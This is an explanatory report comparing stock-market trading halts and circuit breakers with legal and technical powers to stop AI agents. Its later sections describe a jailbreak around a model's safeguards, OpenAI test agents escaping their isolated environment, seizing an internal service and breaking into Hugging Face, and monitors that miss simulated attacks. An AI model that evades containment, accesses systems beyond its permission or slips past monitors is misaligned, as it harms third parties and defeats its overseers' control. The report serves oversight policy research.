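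A price may drop sharply because there are temporarily too few buyers, in which case it should recover, or because the asset has lost value, in which case a halt only delays the new price. A price trigger halts trading in both cases. An official who also looks at liquidity and volatility can, in theory, halt trading only when the market is truly illiquid. Subrahmanyam concludes that discretionary halts can do better because officials bring more information to the decision. He adds that the right threshold differs between markets and over time, so even setting an automatic trigger takes judgement.

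Suppose a stock falls by 10 per cent within minutes on 40 occasions, 10 times because buyers are missing and 30 times because of bad news. A 10 per cent trigger halts trading all 40 times, and 30 of those halts are needless. An official who judges correctly four times out of five halts trading in 8 of the 10 falls caused by missing buyers and 6 of the 30 caused by bad news. She avoids 24 needless halts but misses two needed ones. The trigger is still better if missing a needed halt does more than 12 times as much harm as a needless halt.

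The argument also holds only if officials are watching, can act in time and want to protect investors. The first two conditions failed badly in the nickel crisis. Subrahmanyam himself warned that investors may lose trust in a market if they think officials halt it arbitrarily. He suggested writing the power into an exchange's charter but using it rarely.

Spain's stock market used both human decisions and automatic triggers, so the two can be compared. The regulator could suspend a stock for as long as it thought necessary, while automatic limits kept most stocks within 15 per cent of the previous day's close. Kim, Yagüe and Yang (2003), in *Trading Halts or Price Limits*, found that volatility stayed the same after suspensions but rose after stocks hit their limits. Bid-ask spreads narrowed after suspensions and widened after stocks hit the lower limit.

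This supports Subrahmanyam, but only weakly. The suspended companies were larger and more actively traded than those that hit price limits, and the regulator usually announced a reason for a suspension, while the cause of a limit hit was often unclear. Suspended stocks also reopened through an auction. Any of these differences could have made trading calmer, even without better judgement by officials. Kim and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment from 1990 with the opposite result. Prices adjusted to news fastest with no interruption, more slowly with price limits, and most slowly with trading halts. But all the traders in that experiment had the same information, so a halt was less useful to them than it would be in a real market.

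Tel Aviv's exchange closed during the October 1987 crash because orders had become very one-sided. According to a study that Subrahmanyam cites, the closure smoothed price swings around the crash but did not change how far prices eventually fell.

### The magnet effect

A published threshold gives traders a reason to act before the price reaches it. Suppose trading will stop for the day if an index falls by 7 per cent, and it has already fallen by 6. A fund that needs cash tonight had planned to sell slowly over the afternoon. It now sells everything at once, because in a few minutes it may not be able to sell at all. If enough funds do the same, they push the index down to 7 per cent and cause the halt they feared, a pattern called the magnet effect.

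Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a theoretical model that halts can increase price swings in this way. In the model, if a halt covers both a main market and a smaller one, some traders also move to the smaller market beforehand, and prices there become more volatile.

Some traders may instead hold back. In Subrahmanyam's (1997) *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, well-informed traders place smaller orders to avoid triggering a halt. This makes a halt less likely, but in the model it also raises trading costs for small investors.

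Laboratory markets provide some of the clearest support for the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam describes an experiment by Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman in which people traded faster as the price approached a trigger. In their 2002 follow-up, *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents*, traders did not know whether anyone had inside information, and the circuit breakers did nothing useful. When nobody had inside information, the price even moved away from the asset's true value during temporary halts, possibly because traders had time to imagine that others knew something.

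Evidence from real markets is mixed. Researchers found no magnet effect in Spanish or Taiwanese stocks, and prices of US Treasury bond futures tended to move away from the limit as they neared it. A study of Malaysian stocks found a weak magnet effect and about as much of the opposite effect. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) reports that the wider dispute over circuit breakers has lasted nearly three decades.

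One reason is that the effect is hard to identify. Any price that reaches a threshold has already moved a long way, often at increasing speed, and would sometimes have done so without the threshold. Market-wide triggers also fire too rarely to give researchers many cases. Wong, Kong and Li, in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, call the evidence scanty. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, modelled how trading changed before circuit breakers fired in the worldwide crash of March 2020, but they had only nine events in six countries to study.

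On 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell by 6 per cent but did not reach the 7 per cent threshold for a trading halt. Such near misses would be rare if there were a strong magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches, but a single one is only weak evidence against it.

Traders can rush to beat a halt only if they see it coming. *Harmonized circuit breakers* (Subrahmanyam, 2012), a second review for the British government, was more favourable to triggers. It argued that there should be no magnet effect when a faulty algorithm suddenly sends prices down, because nobody expected the fall. The magnet effect is therefore a better argument against triggers for slow declines, when people have time to decide whether to halt trading, than against triggers for sudden ones, when they don't.

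### Rumours of a halt in October 1987

Discretion should weaken the magnet effect, since traders don't know what price will lead officials to act. But traders can still react to signs that officials are considering a halt.

David Ruder had been chairman of the SEC for 73 days when the stock market crashed on Monday 19 October 1987. Earlier that month he had suggested temporary halts of perhaps 30 minutes. That morning, with prices already falling, reporters at a conference asked whether he would call for one. He said he had recommended nothing so far, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators Yet to Issue Recommendation*, but added that "there is some point, and I don't know what that point is" at which he would want to act, perhaps by talking to NYSE leaders about "a very temporary halt in trading".

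Ruder's remark turned out to have unnerved the markets, and the SEC promised to keep trading open. Although he had been careful and what he said was true, a trader who heard that a halt was possible had much the same reason to sell immediately as one who sees an index approaching the threshold for an automatic halt. The trader in 1987 also knew less about when the halt would come or how long it would last. Prices were already falling when Ruder spoke, so nobody can say how much of the day's 22.6 per cent fall his remark caused.

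The next day the NYSE nearly stopped trading. Its officials proposed a temporary halt because sell orders were nearly overwhelming its systems, but they decided that staying open was crucial to investors' confidence, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. The SEC phoned the Chicago Board Options Exchange at about 12:30 p.m. to warn that the NYSE would announce a halt within minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Received Call From SEC Warning That Halt Was Minutes Away*. Other exchanges need such warnings to stop at the same time, but each call tells more people about a halt that may never happen, and some of them have positions to protect.

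Ruder's successor, Richard Breeden, faced a sharp fall in prices within days of taking office in October 1989 and said nothing in public. The Los Angeles Times' *REBOUND ON WALL STREET* presented his silence as a lesson learned from Ruder. Silence probably was the safer choice, but officials who keep quiet can't easily consult the people a halt would hurt, and investors can't find out what would lead to one. A published threshold avoids this problem because everyone already knows what would trigger a halt.

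### Deciding before the crisis

President Reagan appointed a task force under Nicholas Brady to study the crash. Its report suggested circuit breakers to protect the market system (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). According to Subrahmanyam, the task force worried that rapidly falling prices could spread panic and leave investors with outdated orders in the market. It also feared that people would stop trading if they could not tell what price they would get.

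A circuit breaker has to be in the rules before prices start to fall, so this was also an argument for deciding in advance. The alternative was unplanned halts like those on 20 October 1987, when NYSE specialists, the dealers then responsible for trading in particular stocks, suspended as many as 60 stocks at a time. This forced futures exchanges to stop trading the related contracts for hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Index Futures-Stock Link Spurs Volatility*. Investors could neither sell their shares nor use futures to protect themselves, and they could not have planned for it.

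A published rule lets a fund work out how much cash it would need if it could not sell for 15 minutes, and it lets staff at an options exchange know when to stop trading without a telephone call. Similarly, the economist Lester Telser argued in 1981, before the crash, that price limits were better than discretionary halts because price limits were more predictable. People can also discuss a threshold more calmly before anyone knows who would gain from it.

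But the people who write the rule have to guess which price moves will be dangerous. On 27 October 1997, the outdated American threshold halted trading at 2:36 p.m., after a fall of only about 4.5 per cent. When trading resumed at 3:06, prices fell quickly and by 3:30 had reached a second threshold that closed the market for the day. Many traders were reluctant to resubmit expired orders, so fewer shares were on offer near the market price the next day. An official with discretion would probably have let the market trade that afternoon.

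### Five seconds in May 2010

The most successful automatic halt on record may be a five-second pause during the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. It stopped trading in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that traded at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

That afternoon, a fund manager's computer program was set to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. It sold about 35,000 of them, worth some $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. According to the regulators' report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), traders selling for longer-term reasons in those minutes sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those buying for longer-term reasons bought only about 50,000. Dealers and other short-term traders had to absorb the gap of 30,000, and they were running out of capacity to hold more.

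At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading. The trigger was meant to stop a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price falls to a certain level. The system stopped matching trades if executing those orders would have pushed the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When matching resumed at 2:45:33, selling pressure had eased and buying interest had grown, and the price stabilised and then rose.

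CME Group (2010) said the pause led to the rally that restored equilibrium in the stock market, although it was praising its own system. The pause came at the lowest price of the day, and something would have ended the fall eventually. Still, there is good evidence that the pause helped. The original program, the known source of the selling, kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but buyers came back and the price rose before it stopped. No committee could have met, or even been told about the problem, in the time this took.

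This trigger also used more information than a simple price threshold. It depended on which orders were waiting and what would happen if they went through. That weakens Subrahmanyam's argument for discretion, because a rule can use some of the liquidity information that he thought only officials would use.

The pause did not cover individual stocks, many of which then collapsed and recovered. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Subrahmanyam describes investors who had hedged share trades with futures. When the exchanges cancelled the share trades, the futures trades still stood, and the investors lost money on them. He argues that triggers should therefore stop related markets together.

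### 1,278 halts in one morning

Regulators introduced automatic pauses for single stocks after the Flash Crash. On 24 August 2015, these went off 1,278 times.

Before the US market opened at 9:30 a.m., the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen by more than 5 per cent. The E-mini had fallen by 5 per cent, the most its own limit allowed, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Many NYSE stocks then opened late. InvestmentNews reported in *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* that nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds had not started trading at the open, so traders could not easily tell what the funds were worth.

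The prices of many funds dropped well below the value of their assets. Some investors made this worse by using market orders, which execute at whatever price is available. Of the 1,278 halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. The other 80 per cent of these products had no halts.

These pauses responded to a real problem. A fund trading far below the value of its holdings is in trouble, and a pause gives buyers time to notice. The rules failed when trading resumed, because they applied to each fund separately and reopened it while many of the shares it owned were still not trading. On NYSE Arca, the narrow limits on reopening prices then caused further pauses. A person looking at the whole market could have seen that the funds needed working prices for their holdings more than another five-minute pause.

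### Four days in China and four in March 2020

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. If the CSI 300 share index moved by 5 per cent, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent ended trading for the day. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the new rule, the index fell by 5 per cent. After trading resumed, the loss reached 7 per cent within seven minutes. On 7 January, the market hit both thresholds again, and the session lasted about half an hour, including the pause. Officials suspended the rule that day.

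Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price discovery and contributed to higher volatility. Other researchers studied intraday trading, found no magnet effect between the two thresholds, and argued that China still needed a circuit breaker. Prices could have kept falling after the pause simply because the bad news had not gone away.

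Even so, the thresholds were badly chosen. Once the index had fallen by 5 per cent, a further fall of 2 percentage points would lock investors in until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a strong reason to do so immediately. The second threshold in the American scheme is 6 percentage points below the first and triggers only another short pause.

That scheme halted trading on four days in March 2020, the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, when the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent. The first three halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the one on the 16th came almost at once. The index closed down by 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent, below the level of the halt on three of the four days. The pauses did not reverse the falls, but the market never reached the 13 per cent threshold, and each time it reopened and traded until the close.

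The 16th is also a poor example of the magnet effect. Traders had no time that morning to watch the index approach a 7 per cent fall, though many would have expected a halt because futures had fallen overnight.

The wider gap between the thresholds explains only part of the difference between the two countries. Governments and central banks were also announcing huge support measures in March 2020, and individual investors play a larger part in China's market. Still, a short first pause with a distant second threshold is clearly the safer design, because it gives traders less to fear from the first halt.

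### When is a trigger worth its false alarms?

A calculation shows why speed matters a lot in some emergencies and hardly at all in others. Suppose an emergency has caused a loss of $1 million when it begins to show, and the loss doubles every *d* minutes. After *t* minutes, the loss is 2^(*t/d*) million dollars. Suppose also that an automatic trigger stops the emergency after 1 minute, and people stop it after 60.

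The trigger also goes off by mistake 20 times a year, and each false alarm costs $5 million, so it has to save at least $100 million a year to be worth having. These figures are invented, and the example assumes for simplicity that the officials never make a mistake.

| | Loss doubles every 5 minutes | Loss doubles every day |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a trigger stops it after 1 minute | $1.15 million | $1.0005 million |
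| Loss if people stop it after 60 minutes | $4.1 billion | $1.03 million |
| Saving from the trigger, per emergency | About $4.1 billion | About $29,000 |
| Emergencies needed to justify $100 million a year | One every 41 years | About 3,470 a year |

An automatic trigger is worth having when losses double every five minutes, even if it prevents only one disaster in 40 years. If losses double every day, the trigger would have to stop more than nine emergencies a day to prevent more harm than its false alarms cause. People should handle these slower emergencies, and they can take an afternoon to decide.

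Between these extremes, the answer depends on how quickly people respond. With one emergency a year and losses that double every five minutes, the trigger is worthwhile only if people would take more than about 33 minutes to respond. That threshold falls to 17 minutes with ten emergencies a year and rises to 50 with one every ten years. If people always take an hour and there is one emergency a year, the trigger is worthwhile only if losses double about every nine minutes or faster.

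An exchange can therefore reduce its need for an automatic trigger by making its staff respond faster. If it trains its night staff to halt a market within 15 minutes, it may not need a trigger that produces so many false alarms. The LME responded so slowly in 2022 that almost any trigger would have been justified.

Real losses stop doubling when traders run out of money or buyers return, so an hour's delay would usually cost less than $4.1 billion. A trigger also misses some emergencies. The American market-wide circuit breaker, for example, didn't trip during the Flash Crash. If a trigger catches only half of all emergencies, emergencies must happen twice as often to justify using it. Lowering the threshold would catch more emergencies but also cause more false alarms.

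### Who gains from a halt, and who answers for it?

Automatic triggers can reflect conflicts of interest, because people write the rules. Moser (1990), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argued that private interests had shaped the exchanges' early circuit breakers. Some of these stopped trading when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance, which protected the dealers who would otherwise have had to take the other side. The designers gave less weight to losses among the wider public, because those losses did not affect what people invested in the exchange.

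A conflict of interest is easier to detect in a rule than in a single decision. An American exchange has to file its rule with the SEC, and competitors and investors can object before anyone knows who will need to sell on the day it applies. Officials who order a discretionary halt often know who will gain from it. At the LME, members who could not meet margin calls were asking for help on the morning that executives cancelled the trades. In their study of halts in individual stocks, Marshall, Rogers and Zechman also found signs that exchanges used their discretion to benefit their own constituents.

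Anyone with the price data can check whether a trigger worked as its rule required. A person's judgement is much harder to review, especially if nobody wrote down the reasons. But a trigger lets officials who chose a bad threshold avoid responsibility by saying they only followed the rule. China's officials withdrew their trigger after two bad days, while American regulators kept thresholds in index points until after the halt of October 1997.

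### Using a trigger first and people afterwards

The best arrangement for fast emergencies is usually a short automatic pause followed by a human decision. The pause limits the damage while people find out what is happening, and they can then extend it, lift it early or change its terms.

Between November 1999 and May 2001, Spain combined automatic triggers with human judgment. When a stock hit its automatic price limit, a supervisory committee could suspend trading in it and review its liquidity, its volatility, the number of orders and any recent news before deciding whether to widen the limit. For example, the committee could let the price rise further if the company had announced a merger, or keep the limit where it was if there was no news and hardly any buyers. This deals with Subrahmanyam's main objection to triggers, because people still judge the cause of the price move, but only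 after trading has stopped.

It also makes false alarms cheaper. In the example above, suppose staff can spot a false alarm and lift the pause early enough to cut its cost from $5 million to $1 million. The trigger then costs $20 million a year. With one emergency a year and losses that double every five minutes, the trigger is worthwhile if people would otherwise take more than 22 minutes to act, down from 33.

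This only works if people are available during the pause. In March 2020 they were already on a conference call and could have acted if a clearing house had failed. A five-minute pause at 3 a.m. is little use if the person who can extend it takes half an hour to wake up and log in, so the exchange needs either a longer pause at night or someone on duty with the power to decide.

The rules also have to specify what happens if nobody decides. A short pause should normally end automatically, with an auction, because otherwise a false alarm could keep investors from trading until an official ends the pause. But repeated pauses are a sign that the automatic process isn't working, so a senior person should then step in.

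On 24 August 2015, staff could not have judged each of 327 funds separately in one morning. They needed to notice that the same thing was happening to hundreds of funds at once and widen the limits on reopening prices for all of them.

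## Who can order AI agents to stop today?

No American official can suspend an AI system the way the SEC can suspend trading in a stock. When the US government wanted to restrict access to two AI models in June 2026, it used export controls, which normally limit the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

An AI agent combines a model, which works out the next step, with ordinary software that carries it out. If the model becomes unavailable, the agent stops unless it can switch to another model. On 9 June, the AI company Anthropic released a powerful model, Claude Fable 5, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

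At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter told the company to suspend all access to its Fable and Mythos models by foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*), so it withdrew both models from everyone late that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). An Axios headline the next day put the deadline at 90 minutes, but Anthropic's own statement mentions no deadline.

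The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter cited national security without giving details. The company believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that essentially meant asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. RANE (2026) reported that the order came after Amazon gave the administration a report on a jailbreak that opened access to Mythos 5, which made the White House worry about China. The two accounts may describe the same problem, since getting past Fable's filters would expose much the same abilities as access to Mythos 5, but that is an inference.

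Anthropic complied but disputed the order. It said the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor, but the government gave outsiders no evidence against its account.

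Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated technique, and on 1 July, 19 days after the order, it made Fable 5 available worldwide again.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. They were poorly suited to stopping the models because they restricted who could use them, so a company able to check its users' nationality could presumably have kept serving Americans. Such an order would also do little about an out-of-control agent inside an American company, because its American staff could probably keep running the agent lawfully.

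That same month the government asked another AI company, OpenAI, to delay its GPT-5.6 model. According to Perez, OpenAI complied under protest, and the government relied on voluntary agreements.

### Four questions about any power to stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that a "kill switch" is only a small part of what a stop requires. The law also has to settle what people can interrupt and with what side effects, who may order a stop, what evidence justifies one, and whose knowledge counts in making or challenging the decision.

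In June 2026, stopping the model was technically easy because Anthropic could cut off access within hours. But no AI law gave anyone the authority to decide whether to stop it, and the government had shared its evidence only orally. The government and Anthropic also disagreed about which of them could better judge the model's safety.

Agents also make a halt technically harder to carry out. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent runs on a rented server, uses another company's model and places orders on suppliers' websites. If the model's developer cuts off the agent's access, the agent's software may still send orders the model has already issued. If the retailer blocks one website, the agent may try another. If the cloud company shuts down the server, someone can restart the agent elsewhere.

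Perez lists six places to interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools and websites, the server that runs its software, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the electricity supply. Several companies usually control these. Interrupting the agent at any of them does not cancel orders that suppliers have already received, just as a trading halt does not cancel completed trades.

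### What existing laws allow

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies written to govern AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one. Most of the seven deal with suspending a service or revoking a licence, and three deal with a system that is already running.

The count depends partly on how Perez groups the laws. He counts thirteen similar American state laws on companion chatbots separately, and counting them as one would give seven out of 28. He also leaves out laws that were not written for AI, so the survey omits export controls, even though they produced the most prominent government stop of the year.

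| Law | Who can act | What they can do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Use a "stop" button or similar procedure | When that person decides to |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using a high-risk system | Must suspend its own use | It has reason to think that even use according to the instructions may present a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | Make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The Commission considers it necessary |
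| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The responsible state agencies | Require a temporary suspension or a recall | When necessary after a serious incident |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, do not apply yet. When they do, developers will have to build in a way to stop such a system safely, but no public authority will be able to use it. The Act doesn't define a safe stop. Organisations using such a system will have to suspend it if they suspect a risk, but they will depend heavily on what the developer has told them.

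National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk, and a recall can include disabling use of the system. This route is slower, since the authorities may give the company up to 15 working days to comply.

The Commission has had its power over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, since August 2026. It can fine a provider that refuses to comply up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the strongest of the EU powers because it covers the models that many agents depend on. But it applies to models on the market, so it probably wouldn't cover agents that a developer runs internally on an unreleased model. In a voluntary code, developers also promise to withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves whether they are.

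Korea comes closest to letting an official order an agent to stop at once. Anyone who receives a request must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that developers build an emergency shutdown, so there may be nothing to activate. The condition about lives or bodies probably also excludes most cyberattacks and financial losses. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because the law spreads it across the whole central government without an organisation to support it. But the first agency to notice a danger could act without first finding the right colleague.

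A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

The US President signed Executive Order 14409 a week before the Anthropic directive. The order calls for officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government early access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days. It gives tasks to several departments but does not specify which one leads or who may halt a model. It also states that the section on early access does not authorise compulsory licensing.

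California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the authority that receives the report power to stop the model.

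### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create such a power. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to others, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down.

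The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", but would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

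A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had complied, and the government would have to verify that it had. But the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

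In a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors presented the bill as a response to the June order against Anthropic and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The bill's text might not have authorised an order in either case.

The Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, and a jailbreak that had caused no harm does not clearly qualify. The SEC can issue an emergency order when there is a substantial threat of a disturbance. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing", which might cover the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time. The government could argue that an attack on another company's systems was no longer part of the test, but that dispute could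 delay its response to an emergency.

The House referred the bill to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. It had not become law by early October 2026.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez also studied what had happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI that had 1,480 entries by May 2026. He set aside 80 entries to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether someone could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements under rules he had fixed before applying them to the full set, and he decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI had played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

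| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

In 80 per cent of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. The database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm is less likely to make the news, so this figure is not the rate at which attempts to stop AI fail. Some harms were also over before anyone could have acted. In 2016 a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez counts this as "no stop" because the harm was already complete.

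In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but by Perez's classification 506 lacked the legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. This split depends largely on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Someone who thought the main difficulty was detecting such content would classify many of these cases as technical.

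For agents the result was the reverse. In 30 of the 35 incidents where an agent could have been stopped but something was missing, the missing element was technology. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about the systems that an authority to pause AI agents would mostly deal with. It found only two cases in which a system resisted being stopped: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

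The classifications are also uncertain. The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only about 60 per cent. Their agreement scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five.

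The finding that built-in cut-offs were the rarest kind of stop is probably more reliable than the division into legal and technical gaps, because it relies less on judgments about what might have happened. The most common kind was a company's own decision, so it matters how quickly a company notices a problem and whether its staff are willing to act.

### Three weeks from the first alert

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. OpenAI later published a technical report with the following dates.

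| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a test, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
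| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and starts to contain the agents |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing who was behind it. It announced the attack on 16 July, describing "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems three days later. Hugging Face had no means of switching off another company's agents.

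OpenAI responded about a day after it detected the activity on 19 July. Most of the delay came earlier, and better alarms alone would not have prevented it. On 27 June the alarm worked and staff correctly identified the source, but they let the test continue. On 5 July they intervened, but the managers responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other, and the tests restarted two days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

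### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI paused work in its research systems that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also paused one stage of training on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new procedure in which automated monitors watch the models' internal activity, written reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

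The rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the activity continue because they could explain where it was coming from. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, and it wasn't. The two periods together can still last an hour, long enough for fast agents to do a lot of damage. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

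The procedure covers reinforcement learning, a type of training, and tests in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. For Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring increases the computing power an activity needs by roughly 20 per cent. Nobody outside the company has to agree to a pause or a restart. The wording "expected to" also leaves staff some room to decide otherwise.

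The rule is also separate from OpenAI's main safety policy, though the company plans to add its new safeguards to that policy. Perez found that none of the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provides for halting a model that is already running.

Salesforce, a business software company, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to stop a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, everything on a customer's account. It works by blocking the credentials an agent needs to reach other systems. Salesforce claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

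All these arrangements depend on someone noticing the problem. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it already knew what to look for when it made that claim. The monitors also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what a model is doing, according to research cited by Fortune (2026).

Anthropic has published less flattering results for its own monitoring. It ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each, Axios reports. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the monitors may do better against ordinary misbehaviour. But an agent trying to avoid detection would be more like the simulated attacks. A 30-minute deadline starts only when an alert goes off, so it does not apply to attacks the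 monitors miss.

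## What could an authority to pause AI agents borrow from trading halts?

A company can switch off its own agents, but a problem between several companies' agents may continue after one company does this. Stock markets solved a similar problem by letting one exchange halt trading in a stock on every exchange. Researchers have proposed several similar mechanisms for agents.

### Automatic brakes, delays and emergency orders

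*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), sets out the most detailed automatic scheme. It argues that AI as capable as a person may first appear as a network of specialised agents that pass tasks to one another. It proposes that these agents trade inside a controlled market, separated from the open internet, with built-in circuit breakers.

The circuit breakers would detect a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. A mild alarm would raise the cost of transactions or limit how often certain agents could use outside software. A severe one would pause all "non-essential" activity. Every halt would trigger an investigation, and full activity could resume only after the problem had been diagnosed and, if necessary, contained.

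A stock market's circuit breaker ends its pause after a set time, whether or not anyone understands why prices fell. The scheme instead waits for a diagnosis, which makes the same trouble less likely to start again. But it sets no deadline, so everyone stays stopped if nobody can find the cause.

The scheme also needs a central directory that links each agent to a legal owner. An agent that broke the rules could then lose its identity credentials and any money it had deposited as a guarantee. No such directory covers all agents today, and Tomašev and colleagues present their framework as preparation for future networks.

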